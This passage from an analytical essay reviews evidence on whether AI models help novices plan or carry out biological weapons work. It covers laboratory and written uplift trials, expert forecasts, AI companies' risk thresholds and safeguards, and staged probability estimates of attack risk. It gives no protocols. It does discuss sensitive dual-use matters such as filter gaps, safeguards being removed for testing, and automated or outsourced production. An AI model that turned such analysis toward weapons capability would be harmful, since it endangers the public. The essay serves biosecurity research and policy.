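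Counts of plots involving chatbots have a similar problem, because chatbots are now an ordinary way to look things up. If half of an age group asks chatbots practical questions, police who examine the phones of 50 plotters from that group should expect to find such conversations on about 25 of them, even if AI never improved a plot. The Council of Europe makes the same point about cryptocurrency, which may turn up in terrorism investigations just because young suspects use it in everyday life.

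Plots that police stop early provide even less evidence about production. An arrest at the planning stage can show what someone wanted to do and which tools he consulted, but not whether he could have obtained the parts or made a working device.

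## 2024 to 2026: trials of whether AI helps people do the work

Trials can show how similar people would have performed without AI, which arrest records and company reports mostly can't. The best-known trials concern biology. In most of them, participants answered questions or wrote plans, and in two they did hands-on work with low-risk materials in a supervised laboratory.

### The planning studies of 2024

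In January 2024 RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Thirty-six people, a mix of experts, students and novices, played attackers and wrote plans. Some had the internet and one of two language models, while the rest had only the internet. The plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models were public versions, so they refused some requests.

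OpenAI published its own study a few days later, with 50 students and 50 biologists who held doctorates. It gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. On a ten-point scale, experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Those differences were not statistically significant either.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested models far weaker than today's. They also had judges grade written plans, but didn't test whether the people who wrote them could carry them out.

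### Large gains on a screen

Two years later, there was clear evidence that AI helped people with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Of the 57 participants, ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or without it. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

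Experts had also answered four of the eight sets of questions, and novices with AI beat them on three of the four. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison slightly favors the novices.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, gives the underlying accuracy as about 5% without AI and 17% with it. If those figures are right, novices with AI still got most of the material wrong, despite the large ratio. Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, so the published ratio of 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model.

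Surprisingly, the AI models in the study often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. The novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers or overruled good ones. This hardly matters to an attacker on a written test, since he could copy the model's answers, but he can't hand laboratory work over to it so easily.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested people on writing protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, which is closer to practical work. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if 20 people in 100 succeed without AI, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds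 of 1.175, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times the rate without AI.

AISI scored protocols written by untrained people against a written scale, then tried out a selection of them in the laboratory to check the scale. The result is strong evidence that AI helps untrained people write usable instructions, but it does not show that they could follow them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* overstated this by saying that AISI had tested the capability in a real laboratory. It also reported that AI made a feasible protocol "almost five times more likely", which treats the odds as a probability.

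### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, the largest and longest of its kind. The team recruited 153 people around Boston who had spent no more than two weeks doing the relevant kinds of laboratory work. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours.

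The participants were new to lab work but knew some science. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. All had four hours of training in using language models before they knew which group they would be in. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

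Three of the five tasks formed a core series that modelled how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals and safety training, but no instructions, other teaching or information about the equipment. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from decided whether it passed.

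Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better at cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing outside the body. They finished about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, where 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without. But excluding people who dropped out weakens random assignment's protection against bias, and a study that tests several outcomes will sometimes produce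 a significant result by chance.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by leading AI companies, helped pay for the trial. Those companies would presumably welcome a finding that their products add little danger. That interest had little chance to affect the result, because Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before participants began work and fixed their analysis before learning who had used AI. Kathleen Vogel, who has long studied the social side of weapons science, sat on the advisory board.

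### Why nine completions leave so much open

The risk ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, meaning the AI group succeeded slightly less often than the internet group. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. Chance could have reversed the result, since the ratio would have been about 1.5 if two more people had finished in the AI group and one fewer in the internet group.

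The trial was large enough to detect the difference its designers expected, between a success rate of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. But so few people finished that the trial lost most of its ability to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. Doubling the odds would mean a success rate of about 12%, compared with the internet group's 6.6%.

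The trial does rule out very large effects. By a standard calculation, four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 13%, well below the 40% in the original plan. AI did not make the whole core sequence easy for these novices, using these models, in eight weeks.

Hong and colleagues then looked for a more sensitive measure. They fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for some caution. But it draws on far more of the data than a count of the nine completions, and the best single interpretation of the trial is probably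 that AI gave a modest benefit.

The results on partial progress are consistent with this. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of the second core task. It is hard to know how much this lead would help someone with more than eight weeks. People who get further may need only more time to finish, or the same final obstacle may stop them all.

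The completions also seem to have come from a few unusually capable people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting the third core task, so those who completed the whole sequence were those who managed both of the harder tasks. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four with AI and five without it did. The average is therefore a poor guide to what the most capable novices can do.

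### What the trial left out

The trial measured the skill barrier with the supply barrier removed. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials. Participants had to work out what to ask for, but did not have to find, buy, store or hide it. The researchers also paid them for their time. Hong and colleagues state that they did not test acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory, and that their results do not show that anyone could do either.

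The trial also separated the tasks and simplified some of them. Participants never had to carry their own product through the whole sequence, where an early flaw might have ruined the later steps. The 5% and 7% are therefore the shares of people who passed three related tests, not the chance that a novice would produce a virus. A wealthy group such as Aum Shinrikyo, which could buy its equipment, resembles the trial's participants more than a lone attacker working in a garage does.

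Some conditions of the trial made the work harder than it would be in the real world. Participants could not ask a human for help, post a question on a forum or study at home. They had fixed hours, a fixed end date and little at stake. A determined person might spend a year on the same tasks and pay for lessons. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate how much AI helps in the real world.

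*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which also supplied everything participants needed. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure, five with ChatGPT and five with only the internet. Three people in the ChatGPT group and one in the internet-only group succeeded on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four.

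After a second attempt, the AI group's total rose to four. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but the attempts it describes add up to two. Experts also stepped in whenever a volunteer got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. The team presents the work as a test of method and thinks such studies should focus on how AI helps or misleads people. In an early version of the set-up, for example, volunteers using a model that could see and speak kept getting instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

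### Forecasters expected more

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results before anyone knew them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were too high, and the forecast for participants with AI was about five times the actual result.

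| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off. They expected almost a third of novices to succeed without AI, which suggests that they underestimated the difficulty of their craft rather than exaggerating it. Perhaps people who learned these skills long ago forget how hard the first weeks were. The virologists were more accurate about the effect of AI. They expected it to multiply success by about 1.3, close to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues later estimated from the pooled data. There were only 17 virologists, so the pattern could easily be noise.

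After learning the results, forecasters expected 7% of participants given AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since forecasts of AI's scores on written tests have tended to be too low.

### Wrong advice, not only unpractised hands

When the trial came out, many people took it as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that a chatbot cannot pass on. Some of the participants' responses support this. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how a person's hands should move. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

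The participants were also not very good at using the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. But heavy users of AI did no better at cell culture than light users, so a lack of effort does not explain much of the result.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, offered a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the second core task, which began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer.

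Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials and 12 succeeded. By the new count, 31 of the 60 made their last attempt with a choice that could not have worked. Of the 29 who could have succeeded by hand, 12 did (41%). The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which put success at the manual part at about one in five and made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of them right, and the notebooks showed that a number of people then used the wrong ones.

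This means that bad advice, rather than poor manual skill, caused a good part of the failure. The models of mid-2025 often gave wrong answers at a purely analytical step, and novices could not tell. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had warned that beginners cannot judge an AI's advice, and the notebooks support her warning. But the finding weakens the case for her broader scepticism, because better models can fix bad advice even though they can't practise on someone's behalf.

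Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% an upper figure because nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with a sound choice. The 29 who made one may have been more careful or better informed, and such people would probably also be better at the hands-on work. If all 60 had made a sound choice and done as well as the 29, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. The completion rate would then have been 32% in the AI group compared with 18% in the internet group, a clear benefit from AI on this task.

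Better advice on the second core task would have done less to help people complete all three, because only 18% of the AI group completed the third. Even perfect advice on the second could not have raised the share completing all three above that figure. Of the 29 people who had made a sound choice, 17 still failed. Hands-on work remained hard for most of the novices who reached it, regardless of how many of the earlier failures the models caused.

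Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find a larger benefit, which seems likely for the parts of the work that people do at a screen. But nobody has yet published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and the last prediction that good advice would lead to finished work was wrong by a factor of five.

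### The dispute over tacit knowledge

A week earlier, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) had made a more general case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, drawing on what they put at about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They think people make the barrier look higher than it is by using "tacit knowledge" for two very different things. One is basic laboratory skill, which a beginner can pick up in days or weeks of practice. The other is expert judgement, which takes years to develop and includes working out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has written down.

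As evidence, Jia and colleagues cite the number of people who have the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. Jia and colleagues accept that a lack of expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices, but they object to treating inexperience in a laboratory as a security measure, as Brent and McKelvey had before them.

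The distinction is useful, and the Active Site trial partly supports it. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of novices managed it without a teacher or AI. If that is typical of basic skills, having to learn them would not stop people for long.

The degrees and the competition are weaker evidence. Students have instructors who correct them at the bench, so these numbers are evidence that people can teach the skills, but not that someone working alone and in secret would acquire them. The other two core tasks also fit the argument less well. After 156 hours in a well-stocked laboratory, more than 80% of each group had failed each task. SecureBio's own reanalysis attributes part of one of those failures to bad advice from the AI, but the internet group, which had no AI, did about as badly.

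How much AI helps depends largely on how often the work calls for judgement. If a project needs only skills that a beginner can practise, many people will complete it with time and patience. But if even a few failures occur that the instructions don't cover, a person without judgement gets stuck, and an AI that can diagnose the failure becomes valuable. AISI reports that models are now up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments. This suggests that AI may be able to supply the expert judgement that Jia and colleagues consider hard to acquire, provided the user can describe what they see.

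The strongest claim on this side also comes from AISI. Transformer quotes it as saying its internal studies found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. (A wet lab is a laboratory for hands-on work with chemicals and living material.) This is compatible with the Active Site result, since four people in Active Site's AI group also succeeded at hard tasks. The important measure is how many more people succeed with AI than without it, but AISI has not published its laboratory studies in full, so outsiders can't compare them with anything.

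Automated laboratories could let people order experiments they lack the skill to perform. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the instruments. But people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, and dealt with several equipment failures. It handled only DNA, with no living cells, and Turner notes that the work does not establish that novices could do anything dangerous with it. Because the laboratory still needs skilled staff to keep it running, an attacker would need their own staff or access to someone else's.

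### People who already have some skill

Nearly all this evidence concerns beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that how much AI helps may depend on what the user already knows. Experts can spot bad answers and ask better questions. The review adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Seiichi Endo, who ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, was such a specialist, a trained virologist working outside his field.

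Trials with experts have so far tested only written work. Anthropic's system cards describe a model's abilities and safety tests. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. The 2026 card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives average scores of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, on a scale where 1 is a perfect plan, and none of the plans was fully workable.

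Those ratios are smaller than the novices' 4.16, but experts start from a higher level, so a smaller ratio can mean a larger absolute gain. Going from 0.37 to 0.64 adds 27 points out of 100, while the novices' rise from about 5% to 17%, if the critical blog post is correct, adds 12. The tests differed, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a ratio alone is a poor guide to who benefits most.

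Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of whether AI helps people who are already experienced in lab work. This is a serious gap because the scientists in Anthropic's misuse cases and the bomb-makers of Boko Haram were not beginners, and a person who has mastered the manual work may lack only the kind of advice that models now give well. But someone with those skills may also need little help.

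The gap is due more to a shortage of people than of money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the best-known written tests of AI's knowledge of biology. According to the co-author writing for METR, people able to run the trial were harder to find than funding, and four of them worked on little else for more than a year. Trials with experts would be harder still. Skilled biologists are difficult to recruit in large numbers, and researchers would have to decide what counts as success when the task is new rather than a standard procedure with a known result. These trials would also need closer oversight, because a realistic test of what experts can do with AI comes closer to the misuse it is supposed to prevent.

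## 2025 to 2026: how production barriers enter estimates of AI risk

AI companies release models faster than anyone can run laboratory trials on them. They judge the danger from written tests, expert opinion and whatever laboratory results exist. None of these measures how likely an attack is, so each judgement also relies on an assumption about how hard the physical work would be. Some assessments count that work as a barrier, others assume the attacker has already overcome it, and a few do both in the same document.

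### From test scores to a rating

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what protections such a model needs. A system card reports a particular model's test results. The International AI Safety Report describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each following its own framework, added protections against weapons misuse in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models had become dangerous in this way, but they acted because they couldn't rule it out.

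Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet. That ratio of about 2.5 was below the 2.8 the company had set as its threshold for stronger protections, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic applied the protections anyway because it could not rule out the risk. The decision shows the company's caution, but it is weak evidence that the model could take anyone as far as a working weapon.

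Companies rate the risk that remains after their safeguards, so a rating can change even when production is as hard as before. In February Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company later raised the rating to "low", after disclosing that it had overlooked a gap in its misuse filters for eleven months.

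### Where production counts and where it drops out

Anthropic relies on production barriers most openly when it decides which weapons to leave out. Its February assessment excludes nuclear and radiological weapons because attackers are limited more by access to materials than by knowledge. It gives chemical weapons lower priority because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, and the authorities might detect him before he completed them. It puts diseases that could cause a pandemic first, partly because a single attack could do enormous harm.

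Anthropic also cites the difficulty of production to argue that its safeguards are good enough. It expects that making a biological weapon would take months and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over that time, so a brief lapse in the safeguards should be of limited use. The company admits that it can't be confident about this, and it would trust its safeguards less if a short exchange gave enough help. The argument resembles the one about the Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, where documents alone were not enough to make production work.

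Anthropic treats production differently in its thresholds. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it. This definition includes the physical work, but the tests mostly don't cover it. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and that it had "conservatively" treated earlier, weaker models as if they did. For this threshold, then, Anthropic doesn't measure how hard the weapon is to make or rely on that difficulty to limit the risk.

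The higher threshold, "CB-2", concerns new weapons. A model reaches it by replacing the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Under the definition, this expertise is the primary barrier, and the team already has money, equipment and staff. That fairly describes a state programme, and perhaps a cult as rich as Aum Shinrikyo. A CB-2 result doesn't account for most of the barriers that would stop an individual working alone without those resources.

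Experts in biological and chemical defence drew up catastrophic scenarios with help from Mythos 5.1 and rated their feasibility. They found the scenarios largely feasible, on a scale whose top rating meant that a motivated expert could carry out the plan without significant changes. When Anthropic's own science fellows did a similar exercise, their plans were rated only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the laboratory protocols. The raters in both exercises judged written plans. They also disagreed about how much the model had helped. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four.

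In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate and a specialist in using language models. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plant disease specialists' work from that of the other biologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. AI had largely closed the gap in expertise, but the exercise tested only written plans.

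Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the CB-2 threshold because it had few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. None of these reasons concerns production. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about its predecessor, Mythos 5, in the June card, but called it a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. An outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged the company to expand its tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

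Public bodies have been more reluctant to give a rating. The International AI Safety Report treats material barriers as one reason nobody can say how much AI models' high test scores add to the danger. It adds that laws and treaties keep researchers from testing dangerous tasks directly, so they use harmless substitutes. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy organisation, reports that experts worry that variable biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make credible baselines hard to set. Without a baseline, even an accurate figure for how much AI multiplies the chance of success can't be turned into a probability.

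### A calculation with invented figures

A hypothetical attack requires a sound plan, a working product and successful use. If planning succeeds 50% of the time, production 5% and use 50%, the chance that all three succeed is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0125, or 1.25%.

| Case | Planning | Making | Use | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 50% | 1.25% |
| Perfect planning | 100% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
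| Making improves 1.42-fold | 50% | 7.1% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Both changes | 100% | 7.1% | 50% | 3.6% |

The 1.42 is the pooled estimate from the Active Site laboratory trial, used here only for its size. A given proportional gain has the same effect at any stage, but the stages differ in how much they can improve. Planning already works half the time, so even a perfect adviser can only double the overall chance of success. A ratio of 2.5 on a written test therefore can't carry over to the whole attack in this example. Making could in principle improve twentyfold, so the overall chance depends heavily on whether AI helps with that stage.

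### How the simple product misleads

The multiplication is exact only if each percentage describes people who have already got through the earlier stages. Suppose researchers instead measured the 5% across everyone, and nobody with a bad plan makes a working product. The half with sound plans must then make one 10% of the time, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 2.5%, twice the first answer.

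The benefit of perfect planning then depends on why good planners are also good makers. If they succeed at making things because their plans are good, giving everyone a sound plan raises the overall figure to 5%. If talented people just do both things well, giving their plan to everyone else leaves the figure at 2.5%. The Active Site trial offers some support for each explanation. Bad choices made at a computer explain many of the failures, but the few people who completed all the core tasks also seem to have been unusually capable.

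Attackers can also retry. If each production attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, which raises the whole attack's chance of success from 1.25% to about 10%. But the 5% might instead mean that one person in twenty has the ability and the others never will, in which case ten attempts by each person leave the estimate at 1.25%. Aum's biological failures look more like this second case and the Provisional IRA's mortars more like the first, with odds that may even have improved because its engineers learned from each version. Retries also take time and money and give the police more chances to intervene. Some measured success rates already include retries. Active Site let people repeat each task for eight weeks, so multiplying its results by a number of attempts would count those retries twice.

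The number of people who try matters as much as their skill. Twenty attempts, each with a 1.25% chance of success, would produce 0.25 successes on average. If chatbots encouraged more people to try, bringing the total to a hundred, the average would rise to 1.25 even if nobody's chances improved. The newcomers might well be less able than the others, which would make the increase smaller. A trial of skill can't detect a rise in the number of attempts, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

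Finally, a success in the table could be one device that works once or a workshop that turns out fifty a month. A useful estimate needs the size of the harm as well:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × average harm from a success

An attempt with a 0.01% chance of killing 100,000 people is 125 times less likely to succeed than one with a 1.25% chance of killing four, but its expected toll is 200 times as high (10 deaths compared with 0.05). Nearly every attempt of the larger kind would kill no one, so a long period without deaths from such attempts would be poor evidence that the estimate was too high.

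Anthropic's February ratings seem to follow this logic. The company thought an attack with a new kind of weapon would require several unlikely events in a row and was "highly unlikely". It still rated that risk "low, but with substantial uncertainty", a step above its rating for known weapons, presumably because the harm could be much greater.

### A published estimate with the same structure

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses real figures for a longer chain of factors. Righetti works at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy. His scenario is an epidemic started deliberately by one to five people. The model has six parameters: the number of people at each level of training, the share who could do the laboratory work, how much operational obstacles and the police would reduce that number, the share who would try in a given year, how often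 an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

He then supposed that future AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and also helped attackers plan the operation. In this scenario, the number of people able to carry it out rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of such an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

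Nobody has shown that any model meets the condition these figures depend on. In the Active Site trial, AI did not raise the share of people who completed the core tasks, which were simpler than the work in Righetti's scenario. The 1% is an estimate of the risk in a possible future without further protections, not of today's risk.

Righetti's estimate is also very uncertain. His 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, and the lower end is the same as his central estimate without AI. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. Because they were responding to his model and evidence, their agreement supports his arithmetic more than his inputs. The share of capable people who would try is probably the hardest input to check. Righetti puts it below one in a million per year for every group, and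 no laboratory trial can test that.

Many experts he interviewed said that no single obstacle blocks every attempt and that removing one wouldn't make success certain. This finding is qualitative and doesn't depend on the exact figures. The barriers work like layers, and the effects of weakening several at once multiply. In the invented example, perfect planning multiplies the result by 2 and better production by 1.42, so together they multiply it by 2.84.

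### Which evidence carries over to other technologies

Most of the evidence on armed groups and technology concerns drones, which companies sell ready-made. It shows that these groups can adapt and use a finished product. But their quick adoption of drones is not a reason to expect them to succeed with biological weapons, which they would have to make themselves.

Limiting how many weapons a group can make also offers less protection against contagious disease. Myanmar's price rise hurt groups that needed hundreds of drones. A contagious disease spreads without further production, so a similar rise in the cost of supplies might do little to limit the harm from one successful attack. Someone who expects drone controls to work can therefore still consistently worry about pandemics.

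Findings about people and organisations transfer better. Secrecy hampered both Aum and much richer state programmes, and that problem is not specific to one kind of weapon. Neither is the advantage of having a safe place to practise, which helped both the Provisional IRA and the Islamic State. These findings apply less directly to a lone attacker, who has no colleagues to keep secrets from or learn from.

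Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence on scale-up applies only partly to terrorists, because it concerns weapons that an army could rely on. A terrorist with a contagious agent might need neither that reliability nor large quantities. Her evidence on how hard it is to pass on laboratory skill still applies.

### Automated and outsourced production

Throughout this history, people did the work by hand or closely supervised the machines. Automated laboratories could change that. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated laboratory project on harmless stand-in organisms. The project would take several weeks in reality. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes, with no human guidance once it had started.

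The simulation assumed a well-resourced, advanced facility, so it can help show whether software might replace trained laboratory workers, but not whether an attacker could gain access to such a facility. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would count as concerning. A simulated laboratory also probably has fewer practical problems than a real one such as AutoDNA in Shanghai, which still needed people to keep it running.

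An actor can also pay someone else to make what he can't. Outsourcing affects the barrier in much the same way as automation, because both make him depend less on his own skill and more on access to other people's equipment. In the invented example, if an automated facility raised the success rate for making from 5% to 50%, the success rate for the whole attack would rise from 1.25% to 12.5%. But if only one attacker in ten could get access and the others still worked by hand, the average success rate would be 9.5% for making and about 2.4% for the whole attack.

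Most of the protection would then come from the operators who check customers and orders. They can refuse a job and report it, which is an advantage over relying on attackers' lack of manual skill. But a lapse in one operator's checks could help many attackers at once, whereas each attacker has to acquire manual skill for himself. Automation may therefore leave the barrier high on average but make it less dependable.

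### Precaution and exaggeration

Precaution can be justified even if an attack is unlikely. Anthropic argues that rare catastrophes give few early warnings and that defences against biological weapons are hard to build, so proof of the risk could come only with an attack. The evidence also lags behind the technology, so the Active Site result offers little reassurance about newer models that no longer make the same mistakes. Much like Brent and McKelvey, Anthropic's researchers have argued that sufficiently advanced models may become a source of know-how that is otherwise tacit and hard to obtain.

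*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a September survey by the Institute for Security and Technology of over 100 national security specialists. Seventy percent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The result is good evidence of what these experts believe, but it combines those who think AI already increases the risk with those who expect it to later, and a "meaningful" increase could be large or small.

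Precaution also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. A filter that broad also blocks students, doctors and people working on vaccines. If production barriers are as high as Ouagrham-Gormley thinks, those users lose a lot for a small gain in safety.

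An early sceptical article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that language models make mistakes and that much or all of the relevant information was already available to anyone good at searching the internet. These arguments are weaker now, because novices with AI have since far outscored novices with only the internet on written tasks. The article pointed out that no deliberate use of disease has had a major impact on a conflict, and this point has held up better. The forecasters who expected too much of Active Site's AI group also show that informed people can overestimate what good advice will achieve.

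Staged estimates can easily exaggerate risk because cautious assumptions multiply. An analyst who doubles each of five uncertain figures to be safe overstates the result by a factor of 32, and halving each figure understates it by the same factor. It is better to make each figure as accurate as possible and apply caution later, when choosing safeguards, because people can then weigh the extra caution against its downsides. Anthropic does this with its CB-1 label, protecting its models as if they had crossed the threshold without asserting that they have. The label is a precaution, so it does not prove that novices can make these weapons.
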